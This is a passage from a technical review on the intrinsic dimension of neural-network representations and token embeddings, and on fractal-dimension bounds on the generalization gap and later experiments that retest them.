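The estimate doubles because the strip becomes wider than the distance between sample points, although no layer adds a dimension. With a million points instead of 1,000, neighbours would be much closer together than the strip is wide even before any stretching, so the estimate would already be nearly two.

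A rise of this kind occurs at a particular scale. It means the early layers have enlarged differences between inputs that were previously too small to matter among neighbours. Ansuini and colleagues wrote that for real data "the intrinsic dimension always depends on the scale" of distances. The same thing happens in the strip, in their artificially brightened digits, and in the stretched surface in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*.

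Schulte and Rügamer suggest that future estimators should at least give values that do not increase from layer to layer. On the strip, an estimator could meet this requirement only by counting the width of 0.0001 as a dimension, and it would then also count noise of that size. For most purposes, an estimate of one is more useful.

If the estimates are lower bounds, the theorem implies that every earlier layer, and the images themselves, have a dimension at least as high as the estimated peak. The peaks of 100 to 120 for single ImageNet categories would then mean that Pope and colleagues' estimates for ImageNet as a whole, at most 43, are much too low. This reasoning fails if small variations in many coordinates have inflated the peak.

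The tendency of estimators to underestimate high dimensions does not explain the rise and fall either. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* compares each layer with simulated balls of known dimension, up to 400, that contain the same number of points. This should remove much of the bias, yet the estimated dimension still rose and fell across the layers of four image networks.

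The height of the peak is much less certain, because two versions of the method differed there by 100 to 214 dimensions. They treat the angles between neighbours differently, and one is sensitive to uneven activation lengths, which arise when some inputs produce much larger activations than others. On artificial data of dimension 70 with uneven lengths, this version estimated 22.8, but 71.9 after the researchers removed the differences in length. So a difference between two layers' estimates can also reflect how uneven their activation lengths are.

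### Whether token embeddings form a smooth surface

Estimating a single dimension for a layer assumes that its points lie on or near something like a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption for the input to language models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. A token embedding is the fixed vector a model assigns to a token before it processes any context, so each model has one point per vocabulary entry.

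For each token, they counted the other tokens within distance $r$ and plotted the logarithm of the count against $\log r$. On a manifold that bends only gently, the slope is constant and equals the dimension. They also tested a looser hypothesis, the fibre bundle, which allows a surface to have some thickness. In a fibre bundle the slope can fall with distance but never rise. Their example is a narrow strip, where the slope is two at distances below the width and one at larger distances. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) applies the method to a reinforcement-learning model and describes a thick sheet whose slope falls from three to two. A significant change of slope is therefore evidence against a manifold, and a significant rise is evidence against both hypotheses.

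The table shows how many tokens failed each test, how many would fail the manifold test by chance at the threshold of 0.001, and the median slope at short and long distances.

| Model | Tokens | Fail manifold test | Expected by chance | Fail bundle test | Median slope, short | Median slope, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
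| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues concluded that none of the four sets of embeddings is a manifold and that three are not fibre bundles either. The number of tokens that failed the test is weak evidence for this, because it is close to what chance would produce. They write that their p-values account for multiple testing, but the values they list for individual tokens look uncorrected. In Pythia, 42 of the 54 listed p-values lie between 0.0001 and 0.001, and chance would produce about 45 in that range. The lowest p-value in each model, between $4\times10^{-9}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$, is too small to be a chance result even among 50,000 tokens, so a few tokens in each model probably do have irregular surroundings.

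Their other argument is that the slope varies greatly from token to token, so the embeddings have no single dimension. Half of Mistral's tokens have short-distance slopes between 9 and 220. Some of this variation must be estimation error, since 32,016 points cannot establish a dimension of 4,096, the number of coordinates.

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve if the curve may bend sharply enough, so the manifold hypothesis can be wrong only if it limits curvature. Robinson and colleagues set this limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that a failed test may indicate a smooth but strongly curved surface instead of a true irregularity. They also proved that, under certain conditions, irregularities persist into a model's output. They inferred that prompts containing the affected tokens give unstable answers, but left experiments on this to future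 work.

Published responses have mostly accepted the result but narrowed its scope. *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that it concerns embeddings without context, and that the irregularities may or may not persist in later layers. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) drops the assumption that tokens lie on a single smooth surface, and assumes only that small neighbourhoods of related tokens lie near one or a few low-dimensional surfaces. A local estimate can still make sense under that assumption, but an average over the whole vocabulary would mix surfaces of different dimensions.

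Mabrok accepts that the raw embeddings fail the test and models the representations from the first layer onwards as a smooth manifold. The model still assumes that the embeddings lie on a smooth initial manifold, but any finite set of points meets this condition unless the curvature is limited. Mabrok also cites low estimates of intrinsic dimension as confirmation that the later layers form a manifold. They cannot confirm this, because TwoNN and the MLE return a number for almost any cloud of points, whether or not it forms a manifold.

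## Bounds on the generalization gap from the fractal dimension of training

Theorists have proved upper bounds on the generalization gap itself using the other kind of point cloud, the weights that a network passes through in training. In these bounds, the dimension of the training trajectory replaces the number of parameters.

Classical bounds must hold for every setting of the weights at once, including settings that no training run would reach. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) recounts a 2019 proof by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter that this approach cannot work for deep learning. Any fixed set of weights large enough to be useful contains networks that have memorized random noise, so a bound that covers the whole set is vacuous, meaning that it exceeds the largest possible gap. A training run visits only a thin path through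 the space of weights, and a bound that covers only that path could be much tighter.

### The covering argument

The proof starts with a single setting $w$, chosen before anyone sees the training data. Suppose the loss on one example always lies between 0 and $B$, and there are $n$ training examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers, limits the chance of a large gap:

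$$P\big(|\hat R(w)-R(w)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2}.$$

With $N$ settings, the chance that at least one of them has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $N$ times as large. Setting that chance equal to a small number $\gamma$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

To count balls instead of weight settings on a continuous path, the proof assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the weights with constant $L$, so moving the weights by $\delta$ changes the loss by at most $L\delta$. One can then cover the path with balls of radius $\delta$ and check the gap only at their centres. At any other point on the path, the gap differs from the gap at the nearest centre by at most $2L\delta$, because the training error and the expected error each change by at most $L\delta$.

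If the path has box dimension $d$, the number of balls is about $\delta^{-d}$. Choosing $\delta=1/(L\sqrt n)$ makes the extra error $2/\sqrt n$ and $\log N$ about $\tfrac d2\log(nL^2)$. Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, round the constants up and obtain, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ and for large enough $n$,

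$$\sup_{w}|\hat R(w)-R(w)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(nL^2)+\log(1/\gamma)}{n}},$$

where the left-hand side is the largest gap anywhere in the covered set.

For 50,000 training images, $B=L=1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a dimension of $d=2$ bounds the generalization gap by 0.03. Replacing $d$ with a parameter count of 20 million gives a bound of 93, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. The Lipschitz constant $L$ has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. With $d=2$, increasing $L$ from 1 to a million raises the bound from 0.03 to 0.06.

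This derivation has a serious problem, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to weights chosen independently of the training data, and the training path depends on that data. Şimşekli and colleagues first get round this by merging the trajectories for all possible training sets into one large set that doesn't depend on the particular data. If the number of possible examples is countable, the Hausdorff dimension of the merged set is no higher than that of its highest-dimensional trajectory. The covering argument needs box dimension, however, and merging can raise box dimension a great deal. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 are a countable collection of single points, so their Hausdorff dimension is zero, but covering them takes as many small intervals of equal length as covering the whole interval, so their box dimension is one. The theorem therefore assumes that the merged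 set is regular enough for the two dimensions to agree, and much of the difficulty lies in whether that assumption holds.

Their second theorem uses the trajectory of the actual run, at the cost of a new constant $M\ge 1$:

$$\sup_{w}|\hat R(w)-R(w)|\le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\log^2(nL^2)+\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

$M$ limits how strongly the path depends on the training data. The assumption is that $P(A\text{ and }E)\le M\,P(A)\,P(E)$ for any event $A$ about the training errors and any event $E$ about which small balls the path passes through. When $M=1$, $A$ and $E$ are independent. The version published at NeurIPS 2020 had a mistake in the statement and proof of this theorem, which Şimşekli and colleagues later corrected.

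This bound is much looser than the first. With the same numbers and $M=1$, it is 0.17 for a two-dimensional trajectory and still 0.10 for a trajectory of dimension zero.

### Four bounds, each with fewer assumptions

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the steps are noisy. Şimşekli and colleagues modelled training as a continuous random process and assumed that this noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large jumps are fairly common. The chance of a jump larger than $x$ falls like $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is called the tail index. At $\alpha=2$ the process is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and has no jumps.

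In such a process, the typical distance covered in time $T$ grows like $T^{1/\alpha}$, so the roughness exponent $H$ from the discussion of coloured noise is $1/\alpha$ and the path has dimension $\alpha$. This dimension does not depend on the number of weights, provided there are at least two. Heavy-tailed noise produces a path of tight clusters joined by long jumps, which takes fewer balls to cover than a random walk. The model therefore predicts that heavier tails go with a smaller gap and that the dimension never exceeds two.

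SGD takes discrete steps, and the continuous approximation is reliable only when the steps are very small. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2021) drops the approximation. It treats each batch as a function that takes the current weights to the next ones, and training as applying one of these functions, chosen at random, at each step.

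Their smallest example has one weight $w$ and two training examples, with losses $w^2/2$ and $w^2/2-w$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of a step, and each step uses one of the two examples at random. The first example moves the weight from $w$ to $(1-\eta)w$ and the second moves it to $(1-\eta)w+\eta$. With $\eta=2/3$ the two moves are

$$w\to\tfrac13 w\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\to\tfrac13 w+\tfrac23 .$$

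After one step, a weight that started between 0 and 1 is in the lowest or the highest third of that interval. After two steps it is in one of four pieces of length $1/9$, and so on. In the long run the weight moves on the Cantor set, which consists of two copies of itself, each a third of the size, and has dimension $\log2/\log3$, about 0.63. With $\eta=1/3$ the two pieces overlap, and the weight can end up anywhere in the interval.

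The bound of Camuto and colleagues uses the dimension of this long-run distribution, which mathematicians call the invariant measure, and limits the gap at a weight setting drawn from it. They can sometimes calculate that dimension in advance. For linear regression with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the dimension is at most

$$\frac{\log(n/b)}{\log\big(1/(1-\eta\lambda)\big)},$$

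where $b$ is the batch size. For settings closer to practice the formula is weak. With 500 batches, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.001$, it allows a dimension of about 62,000.

The theory also assumes that a training step, on average, brings any two settings of the weights closer together. For a network with one hidden layer, Camuto and colleagues prove their estimate only if the penalty on large weights exceeds a term that depends on the data and the curvature of the loss. Large networks, whose loss is nearly flat in many directions, probably do not meet such a condition.

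Birdal and colleagues dropped both the random-process model and the regularity condition that makes Hausdorff and box dimension agree. Their bound is the second theorem of Şimşekli and colleagues with $d$ replaced by the PH dimension, which equals the upper box dimension for any bounded set. The PH dimension can be estimated from tree lengths without a theory of the noise. Birdal and colleagues kept the Lipschitz assumption and the constant $M$.

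The Lipschitz assumption is a poor fit for neural networks. A network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth, and no finite constant holds if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Ordinary distance between weights can also mislead, because two networks with weights that are far apart can behave identically. The common ReLU activation leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves every output the same.

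Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, therefore measure distance by the loss on the $n$ training examples $z_i$:

$$\rho(w,w')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)\big|.$$

Here $\ell(w,z_i)$ is the loss of the network with weights $w$ on example $z_i$. If two settings of the weights are within $\delta$ of each other, their training errors also differ by at most $\delta$, so the proof no longer needs a Lipschitz constant for that step. But two settings with similar losses on the training examples can have different losses on new ones, and the covering argument needs both to be similar. Dupuis and colleagues therefore cut the trajectory into about $\sqrt n$ bands, within each of which the expected loss varies by no more than about $B/\sqrt n$, and cover each band separately.

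Because the data now determine the distances as well as the path, the bound needs a more complicated measure of how the trajectory depends on the data. Dupuis and colleagues can return to a simpler measure by assuming that the coverings change little when one training example is removed, but the bound then shrinks more slowly as the training set grows.

### The mutual-information term

All four bounds contain a term for the dependence of the weights on the training data. Dupuis and colleagues write it as a total mutual information,

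$$I_\infty(S,W)=\log\,\sup_{E}\frac{P_{S,W}(E)}{(P_S\otimes P_W)(E)},$$

where $S$ is the training set and $W$ the trajectory. The numerator is the probability of an event $E$ when the trajectory really comes from that training set, and the denominator is its probability when the two are drawn independently. The supremum picks out the event for which the ratio is largest. The $\log M$ in the earlier bounds plays the same part.

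This term can be large. Suppose the training set consists of $n$ independent draws from a pool of a million equally likely examples, and the exact draws can be identified from the trajectory. Each possible training set has probability $10^{-6n}$, which is also the probability that it occurs together with its own trajectory. If the two were independent, that joint probability would be $10^{-12n}$. The ratio is $10^{6n}$, so $I_\infty$ is about $13.8\,n$. Divided by $n$, the term adds 13.8 under the square root, so for $B=1$ the second bound exceeds 7, however low the dimension of the trajectory.

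Training on the whole dataset at every step, from fixed starting weights, comes close to this case because the data then determine the path completely. Camuto and colleagues point out that the weights converge to a single point, whose dimension is zero, while $M$ can become arbitrarily large. The guarantee can therefore be poor even when the dimension is low. A smaller batch adds randomness, which can raise the dimension and weaken the dependence on the data.

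The term cannot be small in general, because the theorems also apply to networks that memorize. Suppose a network has memorized random labels and has a gap of 0.9 in a loss between 0 and 1, again with 50,000 examples and $L=1$. For the second theorem to hold, the trajectory must have a dimension of about 85, or, if its dimension is two, $\log M$ must be at least about 9,800. With dimension two, the dimension would contribute only 351 to the sum under the square root, before division by $n$.

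Calculating the term for a real network would require the probability of its trajectory under every training set the data source could have produced. Nobody knows that source exactly, and each possible training set would need many training runs. Sampling would not solve the problem, because the supremum depends on the most extreme ratio, which may belong to an event too rare to appear in any sample. Leroux and colleagues report that such terms can be bounded for one idealized process, continuous Langevin dynamics, in which training follows the gradient with added Gaussian noise. They know of no usable bound for SGD or for Adam, another widely used training method.

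In 2026, Mario Tuci and colleagues published a bound that keeps the fractal dimension but replaces the mutual information with a stability constant $\beta_n$, which limits how much the losses along a trajectory change when one training example is swapped. The bound shrinks like $\beta_n^{1/3}$. Even if $\beta_n$ is as small as $1/n$, halving the bound takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The constant is easier to interpret than the mutual information, but it is still an assumption about the training method that someone has to justify for each network.

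### The original experiments

Nobody could evaluate the full bounds, so the experiments only tested whether the part that contains the dimension rises and falls with the gap. The theorems don't imply that it does, because an upper bound on the gap allows a network with a high-dimensional trajectory to have no gap. Dupuis and colleagues also proved a lower bound for a fixed set of weights, but they note that it can be negative, in which case it doesn't rule out a gap of zero.

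Şimşekli and colleagues trained VGG image classifiers with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million weights on CIFAR-10, using learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01 and batch sizes from 32 to 256. They estimated a tail index for each layer from the weights visited in the last pass through the data and used the largest as an upper limit on the dimension. The gap in accuracy rose with this index. The 4-layer network had far fewer weights than the others but a higher index and a larger gap, which favours the index over the parameter count as a predictor. However, some estimates exceeded two, which the theory does not allow, and Şimşekli and colleagues attribute this to the estimator. They measured the tails of the noise, so inferring the dimension of the training path relies on their model of training.

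They also ran a cleaner test on a classifier with ten weights, which followed a heavy-tailed random process independent of the data. This independence makes $M=1$, so the test checks only the covering part of the theory. As that part predicts, the largest generalization gap along the path was smaller when the tail index was lower.

Camuto and colleagues tested a quantity from their bound that depends on how much a training step stretches or shrinks distances. It correlated positively with the generalization gap for convolutional and fully connected networks trained on two image collections and on Boston house prices, with p-values below 0.001. According to the theory, this quantity should fall as the learning rate rises. It did for the networks trained on house prices, but the classifiers showed no clear pattern.

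Birdal and colleagues were the first to estimate the dimension directly from the recorded weights. They trained AlexNet, two fully connected networks and a nine-layer convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 and batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128. They estimated each PH dimension from only 200 to 1,000 points. Across these networks, a lower PH dimension was associated with higher test accuracy and a smaller generalization gap. The pattern also held when they trained AlexNet with Adam or RMSProp instead.

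For AlexNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-100, the reported Kendall's coefficient between the dimension and the gap was 0.93 for a batch size of 64, 0.36 for 100 and 0.73 for 128. The coefficient is the share of pairs of networks that the dimension and the gap rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Each value probably comes from few networks. If the 0.36 comes from eight, then 19 of the 28 pairs agree, and chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about once in seven tries.

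They also tested the estimator on data of known dimension, the fifth of the checks drawn from the chaos literature. They simulated heavy-tailed random processes in 128 coordinates, with tail indices from 1 to 2 that determine each path's true dimension, and recorded 100 to 1,500 points per path. The PH estimate came close to the true dimension as the number of points grew, with a slight overestimate. The correlation dimension was almost as accurate. TwoNN did poorly because it assumes locally constant density, which fails for a path with large jumps, but it did well on points spread over a sphere, where the assumption holds.

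This is a better calibration than most estimates for representations have received, because the artificial data resemble the object of study, but it covers only dimensions up to two. Birdal and colleagues estimated dimensions from 3.2 to 4.2 for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and the estimates rose with the learning rate. These values exceed both the calibrated range and the heavy-tailed model's maximum of two. One possible reason is that the weights had stopped drifting and were moving back and forth around a minimum, since the estimate for bounded random noise rises above two once the path begins to return. Birdal and colleagues did not report estimates for a random walk matched to a real training run, which would have been the natural null model.

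Their one attempt to lower the dimension directly also used LeNet-5. They added the estimated dimension of the most recent weights to the loss and compared ten runs with and without this penalty at five learning rates.

| Learning rate | Dimension without penalty | Dimension with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| 0.0025 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| 0.005 | 3.54 | 3.30 |
| 0.0075 | 3.67 | 3.43 |
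| 0.01 | 4.20 | 3.75 |

Accuracy on new images was significantly higher with the penalty at every learning rate except 0.01, where the penalty lowered the dimension most. So the gain in accuracy did not follow the fall in dimension. The penalty may have helped in some other way, for example by steadying the last steps of training.

Dupuis and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on a larger scale. They used AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and they used fully connected networks of five and seven layers on both MNIST and a regression task predicting Californian house prices. They trained each network at six learning rates and six batch sizes until it was near a minimum, then recorded the next 5,000 steps. They also trained the fully connected networks from ten random starts. The table compares the dimension based on ordinary distance with the dimension based on the loss. The rank correlation covers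 the whole grid of settings. The granulated coefficient is a Kendall coefficient computed only among networks that differ in a single setting and then averaged, which reduces the influence of the other setting.

| Network and data | Rank correlation, ordinary distance | Rank correlation, loss distance | Granulated, ordinary distance | Granulated, loss distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
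| 7 layers, house prices | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The loss-based dimension has the higher correlation in every row, and the improvement is largest for house prices. Computing the loss distance from 40 per cent of the training examples reduces the computation and hardly changed the results. The correlation was weaker at the highest learning rates and smallest batches, and they suspect that these noisier trajectories need more points.

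For the classifiers, the experiment does not match the theorem exactly. A network classifies each training image either correctly or incorrectly, so only finitely many results are possible and a dimension based on accuracy would be zero. Dupuis and colleagues therefore computed distances from cross-entropy, the training loss, and compared the resulting dimension with the gap in accuracy. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, while the theorem assumes a bounded loss.

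In most of these comparisons, the networks differed mainly in learning rate and batch size, which affect both the generalization gap and the roughness of the training path. The granulated coefficient holds one of these settings fixed, but the other still changes both the gap and the roughness. Tan and colleagues later retested the link with this problem in mind.

### A finite list of weights has dimension zero

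A real training run produces a finite list of weight settings, and any finite set has dimension zero. Dupuis and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and treat the list as an approximation to an infinite trajectory. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, also note that the theory assumes continuous training and that no program can compute the PH dimension exactly.

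A training run has no dimension apart from the infinite set used to idealize it, so its dimension depends on which set is chosen. Şimşekli and colleagues turn the discrete steps into a continuous process by drawing a straight line from each setting of the weights to the next. The resulting chain of line segments has dimension one, however jagged it looks, yet their heavy-tailed model assigns the same run a dimension of up to two. Camuto and colleagues instead use the dimension of the distribution that endless training would produce, which is 0.63 in their smallest example.

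If counting were the only difficulty, the theorems would not need an idealization. A list of 5,000 settings of the weights is short enough to bound without using dimension, by putting $N=5{,}000$ directly into the first step of the covering argument. With 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this gives a limit of 0.011 on the gap, or 0.006 for the final network alone. These limits are smaller than any that the fractal bounds provide, but they would be wrong for most real networks, whose gaps are often at least ten times as large. They fail because training uses the data to choose the weights.

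Another problem is that the dimension is estimated at a scale that the proof does not use. The proof counts balls of radius $1/(L\sqrt n)$, which is about 0.000004 for $L=1{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$ examples. If a training step moves the weights further than that, each recorded setting sits in its own ball at this radius. The estimate comes from the slope of the tree length, which depends on the much larger distances between recorded settings.

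Dupuis and colleagues defend the approximation because the PH dimension of an infinite set is defined through its finite subsets. This would justify the estimate if the recorded weights were sampled from a fixed set and recording more of them filled in that set. But while the weights are still drifting, further training lengthens the path without adding detail to the part already covered. A smaller learning rate would add detail, but it would also change the noise whose roughness the dimension is meant to measure. Camuto and colleagues use the long-run distribution of the weights, which is fixed, and further training does fill it in if the weights return many times to the same neighbourhoods. In a space with millions of coordinates, 5,000 steps are unlikely to be enough for that.

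## Retesting the link between trajectory dimension and generalization

Dupuis and colleagues reported rank correlations of up to 0.93 between the dimension of training trajectories and the generalization gap. Their networks differed in learning rate and batch size, which could affect both the dimension and the gap. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same code and added tests to separate the effect of the dimension from that of these settings.

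### The same grid, with one more predictor

Tan and colleagues used the same networks, data and 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size as Dupuis and colleagues. Learning rates ran from 0.001 to 0.01 for house prices and from 0.005 to 0.1 for images, and batch sizes from 32 to 200 or 256. They kept the learning rate constant during training and used neither dropout nor weight decay, to stay within the assumptions of the theory. They counted an image classifier as converged when it labeled every training image correctly, and a house-price network when its training error changed by less than 0.5 per cent over 2,000 steps. As before, they took the next 5,000 steps as the trajectory. They trained the fully connected networks from ten random starts per setting and AlexNet from one.

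They correlated the generalization gap with the two dimensions and with two simpler quantities, the length of the final weight vector and the learning rate divided by the batch size. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network and data | Dimension, ordinary distance | Dimension, loss distance | Length of final weights | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
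| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

For all three image classifiers, the ratio predicts the gap almost perfectly. The minus sign means that a higher ratio goes with a smaller gap. The user sets the ratio before training, so it cannot measure what a network has learned. Yet it predicts the gap better than the dimension does, which suggests that the dimension might correlate with the gap only because both depend on the ratio. For house prices, the ratio is a weak predictor, and this explanation is less straightforward.

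Theory gives a reason to expect the ratio of learning rate to batch size to matter. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) reviews models of SGD near a minimum, where the loss pulls the weights back and the random choice of batches perturbs them. The variance of the perturbations is proportional to this ratio, so the ratio determines how widely the weights scatter. Luo and Wang also trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and batch sizes but the same ratio, and the accuracy curves matched closely on both training and validation images.

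Only the result for AlexNet's loss-based dimension directly contradicts the original study. Dupuis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between this dimension and the generalization gap. Tan and colleagues found −0.31, because several networks with high learning rates had very high dimensions and small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not explain why the original study had no such networks, though all of them had fitted the training images perfectly.

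The loss-based estimate may be unstable for AlexNet. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps after convergence and estimated the dimension from each block of 5,000. For AlexNet, the loss-based estimates from the first and last blocks had a rank correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.92 for the estimates based on ordinary distance. An estimate that ranks the same networks so differently 10,000 steps later is unlikely to rank their generalization gaps reliably.

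### Removing the effect of the learning rate

Tan and colleagues then fixed the batch size and calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the part that a third can explain. One predicts the dimension from the learning rate and the gap from the learning rate, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. If $r_{XY}$ is the correlation between dimension and gap, and $Z$ is the learning rate, the result is

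$$r_{XY\cdot Z}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the dimension and the generalization gap have a correlation of 0.8, and the learning rate has a correlation of −0.85 with the dimension and −0.95 with the gap. The product of the last two is about 0.81, nearly equal to 0.8, so the partial correlation between the dimension and the gap is about −0.05, and almost no linear association remains after controlling for the learning rate.

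They used a permutation test to judge whether a remaining correlation could be due to chance. The test shuffles one set of values many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the original. The table counts the results for the six batch sizes, treating a correlation as real if its p-value is below 0.05. "Right sign" means that a higher dimension went with a larger gap, as the theory predicts.

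| Network and data | Ordinary distance: right sign | none | wrong sign | Loss distance: right sign | none | wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary distance, the learning rate can explain most of the correlations. Two of the three "none" results for the seven-layer MNIST network were borderline, at 0.26. Each test used only 60 networks (six learning rates with ten starts each), so it could have missed a correlation below about 0.25.

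The dimension did predict the gap for MNIST networks trained with small batches. For the seven-layer network, using ordinary distance, the partial correlation was 0.81 at a batch size of 32 and 0.68 at 76, but only 0.19 at 256. For the loss-based dimension, the correlation had the right sign at all six batch sizes.

Tan and colleagues suggested that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure, because the learning rate could explain its correlation with the generalization gap in fewer cases. But seven of its seventeen significant correlations have the wrong sign, all from the house-price networks. The correlation over the whole grid was 0.78, but for the five-layer network at a batch size of 200, the partial correlation was −0.65, so among networks trained at similar learning rates, those with a higher dimension tended to have a smaller gap.

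### Comparing networks that differ only in their random start

A partial correlation removes only the part of the learning rate's effect that a simple trend captures. The next test dropped this restriction by comparing networks trained with exactly the same settings. It uses the conditional mutual information,

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_z p(z)\sum_{x,y}p(x,y\mid z)\log\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)},$$

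where $X$ is the dimension, $Y$ the gap and $Z$ the learning rate, at a fixed batch size. The sum is zero if, among networks with the same learning rate, knowing the dimension gives no information about the gap. For comparison, Tan and colleagues shuffled the values within each group of networks that shared a learning rate, which destroys any link inside the group but preserves the effect of the learning rate itself.

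They found no significant dependence between the dimension and the generalization gap in 20 of 24 tests on MNIST, but did find one in 20 of 24 tests on house prices. They interpret this as evidence that the link on MNIST is not directly causal, while a causal link may exist for house prices.

Both conclusions need qualifying. The conditional test could easily miss a modest dependence, because there were only ten networks for each combination of learning rate and batch size, differing only in their random start. This may be why it disagrees with the partial correlation in some cases. For the seven-layer MNIST network at a batch size of 121, the loss-based dimension had a partial correlation of 0.69 with the gap, but the conditional test gave a p-value of 0.30. The two may also disagree because the effect of the learning rate is nonlinear, and the partial correlation removes only part of it.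 For house prices, the conditional test doesn't show whether the dependence is positive or negative, and the partial correlations suggest that much of it is negative.

### Bad starts and wider networks

Tan and colleagues also varied the generalization gap without changing the learning rate or batch size. They used adversarial initialization, a method from Liu and colleagues (2020) that first trains the network on the training images with random labels until it has memorized them. Training on the correct labels then starts from those weights. The resulting network fits the training data but generalizes worse than one trained from random weights.

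They compared the two kinds of initialization over 20 or 30 runs per network, at a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. For AlexNet, both dimensions were higher for the networks that generalized worse, as the theory predicts. For the five-layer MNIST network and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both were lower for the networks that generalized worse. Learning rate and batch size were constant, so they cannot explain these failures. The estimator uses only the last 5,000 steps, and the shape of that part of the trajectory need not reflect earlier memorization.

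The last experiment varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. As such a network gets wider, its accuracy on new images can rise, fall and rise again, a pattern called double descent. The dimension based on ordinary distance followed this pattern, but the generalization gap changed steadily in one direction. This suggests that the dimension can be related to test accuracy and still fail to predict the gap. The loss-based dimension was unstable over these widths. The experiment had only three random starts per width, and some networks never fitted their training images perfectly, so their training was stopped after 250,000 steps.

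### Why the theorems do not prevent these failures

Tan and colleagues offer two conjectures. Real networks may violate the technical assumptions behind the bounds, or the term for the dependence of the weights on the training data may be so large that the dimension hardly matters. The second conjecture has strong support from a version of the bound that Leroux and colleagues give for a finite list of weight settings $w_i$, in which the two contributions are separate:

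$$\sup_i\big(R(w_i)-\hat R(w_i)\big)\le 2L\delta+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_\delta}{n}}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

Here $N_\delta$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the trajectory, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. A trajectory of 5,000 points needs at most 5,000 balls, however small $\delta$ is. So with 50,000 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the term with $N_\delta$ is at most 0.037, whatever the dimension. If a network has a gap of 0.2, the last term must be at least 0.16, which requires an $I_\infty$ of about 300. Most of the allowed gap therefore comes from the last term, which nobody can measure. Adversarial initialization probably makes this term larger, because the starting weights already depend on the training images.

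Tan and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested only plain SGD at a constant learning rate, without batch normalization or regularization. They used a narrow range of settings, with unusual values taken from the original experiment. They found no pattern in when the dimension fails, and they offer no theory to explain the failures. They suggest trying dimensions defined for probability distributions, or models that allow the dimension to vary along the trajectory.

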